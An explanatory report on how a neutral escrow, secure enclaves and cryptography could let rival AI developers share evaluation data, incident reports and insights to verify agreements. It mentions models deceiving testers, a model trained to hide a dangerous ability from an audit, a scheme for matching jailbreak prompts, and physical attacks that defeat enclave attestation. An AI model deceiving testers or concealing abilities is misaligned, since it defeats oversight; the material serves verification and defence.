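# Sharing AI data and algorithmic insights through a neutral escrow: how it could support security agreements between rivals

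## What is an escrow, and what would AI rivals put in one?

An escrow is an arrangement in which a third party holds something of value and uses or releases it only under rules agreed beforehand. In a house sale, for example, the buyer pays the price to a neutral agent and the seller gives the agent a signed deed. Neither party has to go first, because the agent passes the money to the seller and the deed to the buyer only once certain conditions hold, for instance that the seller owns the house and the mortgage lender has sent its money.

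Software firms adapted escrow to hold secrets. A company that depends on custom software wants the source code, the human-readable form of the program, in case its supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. The supplier usually regards that code as one of its most valuable trade secrets. In source-code escrow, the supplier gives a copy to an agent, who passes it to the customer only if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. The same terms apply to AI. A depositor places material in escrow, an escrow agent holds it and applies the rules, and a release condition is the event or finding that lets the material, or an answer computed from it, leave escrow.

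Suppose A and B are frontier developers (companies or state bodies that build the most capable AI models) in rival countries. Each has information that would reassure or help the other, but neither will hand it over. They might both accept an agent, E, which could be an institution, a computer system that both have inspected, or a mixture of the two. Nobody has published a finished design for E, but parts of one appear, often under other names, in research on verifying AI agreements, in computer science work on data sharing, and in economics and competition law.

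### Vault, sealed record, clean room

In the simplest escrow, A deposits something with E, which hands it over when an agreed event occurs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes an AI counterpart called model locking, in which A's chips encrypt a model's weights during training. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run the model. A's researchers can train and test the locked model, but they cannot run it outside an authorised environment until an oversight body issues the decryption key. The escrowed item is therefore the key, while A keeps the encrypted weights. A stricter version would require several parties to approve the release jointly, so that B's government, say, could hold a veto. A will already have trained the model by the time anyone argues about releasing it, so the proposal pairs locking with limits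 on training.

E expects never to open a sealed record. A fixes the contents now, and E looks at them only if a later check or dispute requires it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this for training data and users' prompts. Some checks involve re-running part of a declared workload, so the data has to survive until the check, but it may include medical files or classified intelligence. One suggestion is that the owners of the data keep it themselves and produce it when asked. Another is that the developer gives the inspector only cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that fix a file's contents without revealing them. The inspector picks some fingerprints at random, and the developer stores the files behind those. For example, in March A might give E the fingerprints of the files from a training run. If B disputes A's account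 of the run in September, A has to produce the files, and changing even one character would produce a fingerprint that doesn't match. A could still lose the files, deliberately or by accident, so the rules would need to treat a missing file as a failed check.

The clean room is a protected place, physical or computational, where E analyses deposits and from which only approved answers leave. At least one small trial has involved a frontier developer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes how Anthropic supplied a model and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, supplied code and biology questions. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, put all of this into a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read what runs there. The institute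 could not see the model's weights, and Anthropic could not see the questions, although it could read the code that fed them in. Each side could approve or refuse every computation. After setup, the evaluation took under two hours. The model was GPT-2 and the questions came from a public dataset, so the exercise tested whether two parties could agree on a procedure and carry it out. It provides little evidence of how the enclave would fare against a hostile state.

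### Where the idea comes from

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) worked out the legal and strategic side. It defines an information escrow as a mechanism of "conditional, intermediated communication" and develops the case of sexual harassment most fully. Victims often hesitate to make the first complaint because a lone accuser faces all the retaliation alone. In an allegation escrow, a victim deposits her complaint with an agent who forwards it only if someone else deposits a complaint about the same person. When she deposits it, she does not know whether hers is the first complaint or the one that triggers release, which removes much of the fear of going first. The escrow also makes matching complaints more believable, since the later accuser had no earlier accusation to copy.

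AI developers plausibly face a milder version of this. If A's model deceives its testers, A may stay quiet for fear of being the only company in the headlines. A could instead file a report with E, which would agree to tell both developers if B has filed a similar one.

Ayres and Unkovic acknowledge that the main drawback of an escrow is that an unmatched deposit stays sealed for good. For an AI incident this could be the worst outcome, since a failure that only A has seen may be exactly the one B needs to hear about. They would let depositors go public alone at any time, and the same right would make sense for A. They also describe an escrow that did badly in practice. From 2001 Nebraska offered parties to money lawsuits a settlement escrow, in which an agent announced a deal only if the two sides' secret offers overlapped. Litigants deposited 252 offers but only one case settled, apparently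 because most offers met no counter-offer, and the state dropped the scheme in 2004. A private service, Cybersettle, reported using a similar mechanism in more than 250,000 cases, so such an escrow can work, provided both sides choose to make deposits.

They also group source-code escrow with letters to be opened after a death, because in both cases depositors want the material released even if they later become unable or unwilling to release it themselves. A vault for AI rivals would likewise need to release a deposit without the depositor's cooperation, because B gains nothing if A can take the deposit back the day before the release condition is met.

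The computing side comes from research on data escrow. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Data Station*, built a system at the University of Chicago for organisations that would gain from pooling data but are afraid to share it. They start from the problem that sharing data normally means sending a copy, which nobody can recall. In Data Station, owners upload their data and users submit their computations. An owner's permission specifies who may run which function on which data. For example, A might allow B to run "count failures of this type" on A's incident file and nothing else.

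Each dataset is in one of three modes. In "sealed" mode, nothing can run on it without explicit permission, and other participants do not learn that it exists. In "enclave" mode, the system may compute on it, for example to build an index or train a model, but holds back every result that depends on the data until the owner consents. In "open" mode, a permission already covers the user. If a result draws on data from several owners, their earlier permissions may not cover it, and the system must confirm that each owner allows the release. A log records every request and delivery. Owners can read the entries about their own data, but an outside auditor can read the log only if all participants sign a contract allowing it.

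These modes come close to the clean room and the vault. They fit the sealed record less well, because in Data Station the owner stays in control throughout and can refuse permission. Companies pooling chemistry data would want that control, but a developer suspected of breaking an agreement should not have it. An escrow for verification would have to bind A to open the record when the rules require it.

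In tests, Data Station trained more accurate models in less time than federated learning, in which each party trains on its own data and shares only updates to the model. Its overhead was up to a hundred times lower than that of alternatives that keep data encrypted from end to end. However, it could not protect computation on graphics processors, the chips that run large AI models. Xia and colleagues also set aside law and incentives to solve the technical problem first, which is reasonable for a research prototype but leaves out most of what divides A from B. A follow-up, *Enabling Personal Dataflow Sovereignty via Bolt-on Data Escrow* (2024), applies the same principle to phone apps by having the platform send its computation to the escrow instead of collecting the user's data.

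Researchers disagree about how much E should decide. Ayres and Unkovic see the agent's job as largely clerical, with good rules leaving it little discretion. *Data Coalitions & Escrow Agents* (Henderson and Prewitt, 2023) argues for an agent with judgement, because neither side can tell whether an answer is safe to release without seeing the other side's information, and by then it is too late to refuse. Only someone who sees both the question and the answer can decide, on this view. A clerical E looks easier for rival states to accept, since discretion would give E power and each state would worry that E favoured the other. But some decisions are hard to reduce to fixed rules. For example, it takes expert judgement to tell whether an answer about A's model would reveal one of A's techniques, and A cannot ask B to make that judgement.

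### Arrangements that look similar

"Escrow" already has another meaning in technology policy. In key escrow, a third party holds the keys to people's encrypted communications so that the authorities can listen in. The best-known example is the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993, with two federal agencies holding the keys. Model locking is mechanically similar because someone else holds a decryption key. But A and B would negotiate the terms themselves and accept the same burden, and the aim would be to keep a promise between them rather than to read the messages of people who never consented.

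Companies can already buy AI escrow, which extends source-code escrow to AI suppliers. Codekeeper's *AI escrow. Secure your AI stack end to end*, a sales page, offers storage of a supplier's models, prompts and workflows from $599 a month, with release to the customer on events such as insolvency, discontinued support or a serious breach of contract. A customer cannot deposit the weights of a model that it only uses through a provider. The arrangement assumes that the customer is entitled to the material when such an event occurs. B has no such claim on A's models, and A would not sign an agreement that gave B one.

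Escrow can also hold a pledge. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could place money, assets or even computing power with a third party and get them back only if it keeps its commitments on AI. It finds three difficulties: it is hard to define when the pledge should be returned, any politically feasible sum may look small beside the gains from powerful AI, and a country that has such AI might be able to take the assets back by force. A pledge gives A a reason to keep its commitments, but E also needs information if B is to learn whether A has kept them.

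Open publication needs no agent and is the better choice when a finding can safely go to everyone, but it has no release condition and cannot be undone. A joint laboratory would have researchers from A and B work side by side, as rival powers do in the ITER fusion project. They would learn each other's methods by working together, which an escrow is meant to prevent.

### What A and B could deposit

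Six kinds of material come up repeatedly, and only one, the algorithmic insight, needs much explanation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The definition excludes computing power, raw data and finished models.

| Deposit | Rough size | What E could do with it | What a leak would cost |
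|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results and test questions | Small text files | Compare scores; put B's questions to A's model | Developers could train on the questions and ruin the test; questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves |
| Incident reports | A few pages, plus logs | Match similar failures and warn both sides | Embarrassment and lawsuits; a guide for attackers until someone fixes the flaw |
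| Training data | Tens of terabytes for text alone | Search for forbidden material; re-run part of the training | Loss of private, licensed or classified material, and of a costly collection |
| Training records | Many saved copies of the model, plus logs | Check that the declared training run took place | Exposure of data, methods and the weights themselves |
| Model weights | About 140 gigabytes for 70 billion parameters, 2 terabytes for a trillion | Run agreed tests; control release | The thief can run the model at once |
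| Algorithmic insights | A few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | Test a claimed gain; compare two secret methods | A rival can build better models for years |

The figures for weights assume two bytes per parameter, a common format, and the training data figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts an upper bound of 1,260 petabytes on the logs of a cluster that produces 200 million tokens, or word fragments, per second. That would fill 45,000 hard disks at a cost of about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of a data centre of that size. Training records look just as manageable, though the measurements come from very small models. In *SciCheck* (2026), the saved copies of a network with 500,000 parameters came to 3.8 gigabytes, and the checker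 received only samples of 16 to 77 megabytes. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that fingerprints of GPT-2's weights took up negligible space, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for a method that saves the weights themselves. Computing time is more likely to be an obstacle, since a full check under *SciCheck* took 1.7 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model at 300,000 parameters.

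Size is also a poor guide to how dangerous a leak would be. Model weights are large files kept on known servers, and stealing them gives the thief one working model. An algorithmic insight might be explained in a single conversation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that whoever obtains it can apply it to every later model they build. They add that an insight is worth little to an actor without the chips, data and engineers to use it. This doesn't protect A and B from each other, since a rival frontier developer has all three.

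### Two purposes that pull apart

A and B might want E for either of two reasons. The first is to verify an agreement. Baker and colleagues observe that much of this work is the same whatever the rule, because the inspector has to establish which models, data and code a developer used and then test them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two verification methods that amount to clean rooms. In one, an inspector re-runs part of A's declared work in a "mutually trusted data centre", a computing site that both sides accept as secure enough for secret material. In the other, each country evaluates the other's models inside protected hardware. Scher and Thiergart judged in late 2024 that most verification methods still needed years of research and development.

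The other reason is to work on problems that threaten both. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that rivals do cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. AI safety research is often harder to separate from research that makes models more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them both better behaved and more capable, so sharing a safety method could give B an advantage. The paper concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be the best areas for rivals to cooperate on.

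What A should deposit depends on whether the escrow is meant to verify an agreement or help with a shared problem. To verify an agreement, E needs all of A's training records and weights, and probably its data, because if A can leave out one training run, the rest proves very little. A also has a motive to cheat, so the contents must be fixed before A knows what E will check. Sealed records suit this purpose, with a clean room for the tests, and B needs only a yes or no at the end. For a shared problem, A can choose what to deposit. Half of A's incident reports are still useful to B, but only if B learns enough from them to change something, which a yes or no rarely allows. The natural deposits here are incident reports, test questions and the occasional safety technique, held in a vault that opens on a match or a clean room that gives fuller answers.

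The same deposit can serve both purposes but need opposite rules for each. Suppose B has written a good set of questions for detecting whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. If E uses them to verify A's model, A must not see the questions, because it could train the model to pass. If E uses them to help A make its model safer, A's engineers will want to know which questions the model failed and why. E would need to know which purpose the questions would serve before B deposited anything.

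## How can a neutral party use deposits without exposing them?

A's deposit helps B only if B learns something about it, but it is hard to share only part of a secret. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes three obstacles to doing so.

The copy problem is that whoever receives information can do what they like with it. If A sends B its incident reports so that B can look for one type of failure, B can also read the rest of the reports, keep them and pass them to its government, and A has no technical way to stop it.

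The bundling problem is that the fact B needs usually comes with facts that A wants to hide. Bluemke and colleagues compare it to showing a driving licence in a bar. The barman only needs to know that the customer is old enough, but a date of birth on its own would prove nothing, so he sees the rest of the licence too. Similarly, B might only want to know whether A trained its model on a particular set of virology papers, but the obvious way for A to prove the answer is to show B all of its training data.

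The edit problem is that B cannot tell whether A changed something before sending it. For example, A might submit a cautious version of its model for testing and then sell a different one.

A neutral agent avoids all three, because A can show E everything and E can pass on only a single answer. But E then knows both sides' secrets, so someone has to oversee E. Several tools reduce this problem by letting E, or a computer acting as E, work on deposits that no person at E can read.

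### Protected hardware

The tool closest to everyday use is the trusted execution environment, another name for the secure enclave in the small trial with Anthropic. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with it, so an operator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

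A relies on attestation to learn what the enclave does with its deposit, since encryption alone would not show this. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware identifying the program it is running. As the machine starts up, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the fingerprints. A and B can each build the same software from its source code, calculate the expected fingerprints, and compare them with the signed ones. Each also sends a random number that the signed statement must include, which stops the operator from reusing an old statement. They send their deposits only if the fingerprints and random numbers match.

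Two millionaires could use an enclave to learn which of them is richer. They agree on a short program that takes in their bank balances, outputs which is larger and then deletes everything. Each checks that the enclave is running that program. The program could also be far more complicated, even a pair of AI agents negotiating for the two parties.

An AI test is harder than the millionaires' problem because the programs themselves may contain secrets. A doesn't want B to read the code that runs its model, because that code reveals how the model is built. But B doesn't want to trust its questions to code it hasn't read. Trask and colleagues suggest that A could black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

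Several weaknesses remain even if the hardware works perfectly. Attestation proves which program the machine loaded, but *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's version, notes that this doesn't prove the program is correct. A and B have to find any mistakes themselves. They also have to trust the manufacturer, because the lowest layers of software are closed and outsiders cannot rebuild them. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, which would probably concern a Chinese developer. Large models also run on many chips at once, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted output from one chip may not give an auditor enough information.

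### Cryptography instead of a trusted chip

Secure multi-party computation lets A and B calculate something together without any machine receiving both inputs. Suppose A had 7 serious incidents last year, B had 5, and they want the total. They agree to count on a dial that goes back to 0 after 99. A picks a random number, 62, sends it to B and keeps 45, because the two add up to 107, or 7 on the dial. B picks 31, sends it to A and keeps 74, which add up to 105, or 5 on the dial. A adds the two numbers it holds and gets 76. B does the same and gets 136, or 36 on the dial. They announce these results, which add up to 112, or 12 on the dial. The number each received from the other was random, so neither could work out the other's count from it.

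Multiplication also works but needs extra messages between the parties. Running a large language model takes billions of multiplications for every word, so the main overhead is network traffic. The method also doesn't solve the edit problem, since A could have entered 3 instead of 7.

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate on numbers that it cannot read. In some schemes, multiplying two encrypted numbers produces an encrypted version of their sum. B could encrypt its test questions and send them to A, which would run its model on them and return encrypted answers that only B could decrypt. A would never see the questions, and its weights would never leave its computers. However, Bluemke and colleagues note that this takes heavy computation even for simple tasks. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), a comparison by Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, found that existing privacy techniques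 for chatting with a model either reduced quality or were several orders of magnitude slower, so the laboratory used an enclave instead.

B also couldn't tell whether A had used the model it promised to use. A zero-knowledge proof addresses this by letting A convince B that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose A claims that it can recognise text written by its own model, but won't explain how. B privately tosses a coin to choose between a passage by the model and one by a person, then shows A the passage and asks which it is. A would have about a one in a million chance of getting 20 in a row right by guessing, and B still learns nothing about the method. Practical proofs use mathematical challenges instead of passages. A could give B a fingerprint of its weights, known as a cryptographic commitment, and later prove that the model with that fingerprint got a certain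 score on a test.

Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the test. Two proposals for auditing models with zero-knowledge proofs also assume that the developer can see the whole audit, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). The developer could then prepare the model for the test, for instance by training it to hide a dangerous ability, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes. These proofs are therefore better suited to claims that A can safely check for itself, such as the amount of computation in a training run, than to secret tests.

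Federated learning lets A and B train a model together without handing over their data. Say they want a filter that recognises requests for help with biological weapons, and each has a file of real requests from its users. Each trains the filter on its own file and sends E only the resulting changes to the filter's weights. E averages the changes and sends back an improved filter for the next round.

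The changes can still reveal something about the messages behind them, and A could deliberately send changes that spoil the filter. According to the US standards agency NIST, independent teams tested prototypes of such systems by attacking them in prize challenges run by the United States and Britain. Federated learning also gives both sides a copy of the finished filter, so it is suitable for a shared defence but not for anything A wants to keep to itself.

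### Answers can leak too

All of these tools protect the inputs to a calculation, but the result can still reveal a secret. In the example with the dial, A can subtract its own 7 incidents from the total of 12 and learn that B had 5, even though the cryptography worked perfectly.

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to answers. A procedure is differentially private at level ε if, for any two versions of A's incident file that differ in a single report, no answer is more than e^ε times as likely with one version as with the other, where e is about 2.72. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so someone who sees the answer learns very little about whether any particular report is in the file. To release a count at that level, E would usually add noise that shifts it up or down by about 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters if A has 5,000 reports,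 but it makes the answer useless if A has 12.

Rivals would often be in the second position, because serious incidents are rare. The problem is worse for verification, because an inspector may need to know whether A carried out one forbidden training run, and differential privacy hides whether any single record is present. It works better for broad statistics, such as how often users ask for help with cyberattacks.

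Each further answer leaks a little more. Ten answers with an ε of 0.1 each add up to an ε of 1, which allows a factor of 2.72, so E needs a query budget, a total after which it stops answering. A budget makes sense for exact answers too. If B could ask A's model unlimited questions inside the clean room and take the replies out, it could train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. E should therefore cap the number of questions and, where possible, release scores instead of full replies.

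### Trials with AI developers

OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the trial with Anthropic, began with a simpler arrangement. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* describes how, in 2023, the video platform Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers a sample of made-up data. The researchers used the sample to write their code, and after Dailymotion approved the code, they received only its results. They found that the platform did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Separately, OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI demonstrated a way for outside evaluators to query a training dataset that was not public.

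Dailymotion could read everything the researchers proposed to do, but the 2024 trial had to protect both sides. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the setup. Anthropic's staff ran a server holding GPT-2, and the UK institute's staff ran another holding only five of the public biology questions. Each side also provided a fake version of its asset in the same format, so that a researcher could write the test without seeing the real one.

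Once both organisations had approved the code and checked the enclave, the model and the questions travelled over encrypted connections to the enclave on an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip in Microsoft's cloud. The results went only to the researcher who had started the job, and the enclave then shut down and erased the remaining data.

Writing, approving and running the five-question test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the other 27 minutes or so reaching agreement. The team put the enclave's own effect on speed at under 5% and identified the half-hour of human work as the thing to reduce.

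They also found gaps. The evaluators could see the model's full architecture (its internal design), which was harmless with GPT-2 but would be unacceptable for a secret model. Large groups of chips might leak information through the timing of their messages to each other. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

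OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of Google DeepMind's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the first to protect real secrets on both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the test in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve belonging to AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts. Google could not see the prompts or the replies, and the evaluators could not see the weights.

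The trial used a model small enough for a single H100, so it did not show how to protect one that needs hundreds of chips. *Double Blind Evals* also reports that the trial fell short of its design. Google's engineers could not remove all the proprietary code in the time they had, so AVERI agreed to a setup in which some of the code was neither open to inspection nor restricted to approved functions. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check it. Google was the company under test, yet the enclave ran on its cloud and its own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI could reasonably accept this from a partner, but B could not accept it from a rival like A.

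NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research between OpenMined and the US government's AI testing centre. Developers have commercial reasons to improve enclaves. Anthropic, for example, has published a white paper on using them to protect customers' data and its own weights.

Speed is now a minor obstacle for most tests. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips with the protection on and off. Running a model with protection reduced its output by about 1–3% if the software was set up well, and by 30–40% if it was not. Training on eight chips slowed by 10–13% because the chips had to encrypt the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, but Hazy Research had already found a delay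 of less than 1% on an H100 with a large model and long inputs.

An enclave slows a model more when its internal activity is being recorded. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an experiment by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, that made such recordings of several models, including GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. The enclave added 33–38% to the running time, compared with 5–7% in ordinary use. The recording tool makes the main processor send instructions to the graphics chips one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt each exchange. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the platform, think better software could reduce the delay. Even without that improvement, a third more computing time seems modest for examining a rival's model from the inside.

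### When the host is the adversary

These figures assume the protection holds. Since 2025, researchers have shown several times that it can fail against someone with physical access to the machine.

In the autumn of 2025, university teams published attacks that used a small device attached to a server's memory. One of them, TEE.fail, defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). SecurityWeek reported that the device costs under $1,000 and that the attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's chips, which depends on the Intel or AMD processor beside them. In September 2026, a different team disclosed another attack, DDRop. Its device costs under $200, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reported that no simple software patch is possible. *TEE Anchor*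 (2026) similarly concludes that fixing two of the 2025 attacks requires a hardware change, because they exploit the way current processors encrypt memory.

The manufacturers do not dispute the findings. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix after a similar report. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD did issue firmware updates for a flaw that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in 2026, which could be exploited without physical access.

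The manufacturers' position is reasonable for the customers they have in mind. A business that rents computers from a cloud company worries about hackers and dishonest administrators, but it can usually rely on the company to guard its buildings. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the design assumes the host will not physically attack the chip.

A rival state is a much worse host because it controls the guards and technicians and can take as long as it likes. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that helped to develop one of the 2025 attacks, warned that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry it out without leaving a trace. The attacker might obtain a frontier model's weights. A host that can forge attestation could also send A a valid-looking statement that the agreed program is running when the machine is running something else. A would then lose its secret and be unable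 to detect the loss through attestation.

A also cannot use attestation to learn where the machine is. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could silently redirect a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. A might think it is sending its weights to a guarded building in Geneva when they are going to a laboratory in B's capital.

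For rivals, then, the choice of building matters at least as much as the choice of chip. The obvious choice is the mutually trusted data centre that they might also need for recomputing training runs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers enclaves usable today, on a limited scale, for low-sensitivity information, but expects that protecting states' most important secrets will take serious investment in data-centre security and perhaps a few years of intense work.

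*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* concluded more optimistically in early 2025 that the foundational research problems were solved and that scaling up was a matter of engineering. That still seems about right for companies that share a legal system and use a reputable cloud provider, but too hopeful for rival states, given the attacks researchers have published since.

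### An example: finding the attacks that work on both models

Suppose company A has collected 400 prompts that make its model give dangerous help despite its safety training, and company B has collected 300 for its own model. A prompt that works on both models probably exploits a weakness in training methods the companies share, so both would like to know about it. But each list shows how to get around its owner's safety training, so neither company will show its list to the other.

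*On Collaborative Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Operations Between Allies* (Bogdanov, 2023) proposes something similar for states. Allies would use these tools to warn each other of cyberattacks while keeping control of their own data, and all of NATO would eventually take part. A and B are not allies, so their version has to account for possible cheating.

Sending E fingerprints of their prompts to compare, instead of the prompts themselves, would fail for two reasons. Many attack prompts circulate online, so anyone who obtained the fingerprints could fingerprint well-known attacks and look for matches. E also would not recognize two versions of the same trick, because their fingerprints would differ.

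An enclave allows a better procedure:

1. A and B agree on what counts as a successful attack, and on a limit of 500 prompts each.
2. They agree on a program that compares prompts by meaning instead of exact wording. Both read it and check that the enclave is running it.
3. Each sends its list to the enclave in encrypted form.
4. The program tries each prompt on its owner's model, through the owner's ordinary public service, and discards any that fail. A sees only prompts that it wrote itself, and so does B.
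5. The program compares the remaining prompts, up to 120,000 pairs. It tells A which of A's prompts have a match and tells B which of B's do, then deletes everything.

If there are 30 matches, A learns that close versions of 30 of its attacks also work on B's model, and B learns the same about A's model. Neither has read any of the other's list, and each has revealed a similar amount about its own weaknesses.

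The fourth step addresses the edit problem. Without that step, B could fill its list with guesses, and every match would reveal an attack that works on A's model. B might still rig its public service to fail on the guessed prompts during the check, so the limit of 500 is a second safeguard.

B cannot learn from this procedure about attacks that only A has found, even if they would work on B's model. To find the ones that work, E would have to run A's other 370 prompts against B's model inside the enclave. Suppose 90 of them succeed. If E tells A which ones, A gains 90 new attacks on its rival's product. If E shows them to B, B can repair its model but has seen almost a quarter of A's list. E could instead tell both sides only how many attacks of each type succeeded. If 50 of the 90 disguised the request as fiction, for example, B would know to look for that kind of weakness.

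Even these counts can expose individual results if E repeats the comparison too often. If A adds one prompt to its list and the total rises from 90 to 91, A knows that the new prompt works on B's model. E should therefore run the comparison on fixed dates and accept new prompts only in large batches.

The enclave holds both lists during the comparison, so a host who broke into it would get a catalogue of ways to attack two leading models. A and B could avoid this in the matching step by using secure multi-party computation, which would let them compare the lists without any machine holding both in readable form. This is a small job for a few hundred short texts, but it would make it harder to check for made-up entries. Running A's prompts on B's full model under multi-party computation would be far too slow, and sending them to B's public service would reveal them to B, so that step still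 needs an enclave in a building that neither A nor B controls alone.

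## How can an algorithmic insight be shared when seeing it means having it?

When A and B compare their attack prompts, a simple count can help them even if the prompts stay secret. This rarely works for an algorithmic insight. B wants to know how A trains better models with fewer chips, but once B's engineers have read the explanation, they have everything A could have sold them.

### Which insights leak easily

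Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, sort insights by the stage at which developers use them. Training insights, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data, change how developers build a model. Post-training insights improve an existing model, for example by training it on people's ratings of its answers. Inference insights make a finished model cheaper to run or better at answering, for example by having it write out its reasoning before it replies.

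Four properties affect how easily an insight leaks. The first is size, since people can memorise a sentence but not a large code base. The second is access, or how many employees need the insight to do their jobs. The third is the medium, which may be code, a slide deck or only people's heads. The fourth is observability, or whether outsiders can work out the insight from how a product behaves. RAND's team adds two properties that affect how much a thief would gain: transferability, or whether the insight works on other models and hardware, and shelf life, or how long before the insight goes out of date or someone else discovers it.

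Even the most valuable insights can be hard to protect. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is one of the most important ideas in the field. Experts told RAND that an insight like this could leak through a conversation at a party.

Twenty experts contributed to the study, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in their own time. They judged how feasible various kinds of theft would be for attackers of different strengths. RAND's team then listed 44 ways an insight could get out and described five levels of security. Most frontier developers may already meet much of the first two levels. The top two could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. The panel was small and its ratings are opinions, so the levels are more useful for planning than for measuring how often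 theft happens.

From the second level up, the main defence is to ensure that few people know the whole secret, which is another reason for E to let only software read A's insight.

### What an insight is worth

Researchers usually measure insights in computing power. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains, an innovation reduces the computing power needed to reach a given capability by some factor. A developer can then use less computing power, or use as much as before and get a better model.

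According to RAND's report, the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a four-month lead reduces the computing needed by a factor of 2^(4/8), or about 1.4. If B plans a training run that would cost $1 billion in computing, A's last four months of insights would cut the cost to about $710 million.

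That is the value of everything A learned in those months. A single insight that cuts the cost of training by a fifth makes training 1.25 times as efficient. At the same rate, that is worth 8 × log₂(1.25), or about 2.6 months of progress.

Newer estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. Their range is very wide because they had only three model families for estimating how much extra computing helps. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of tasks that models can complete, which also captures post-training, but it relies on only two model families. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate efficiency gains in running models.

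The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least computing so far, and combines the levels using subjective weights. The lowest is in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which looks at training runs of a small, fixed size.

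| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Value of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Small training runs of a fixed size | 1.9× | 1.2× |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.4× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running models | 3× | 1.4× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks completed | 3.5× | 1.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores on 38 benchmarks | 6× (range 1–50×) | 1.8× (range 1–3.7×) |
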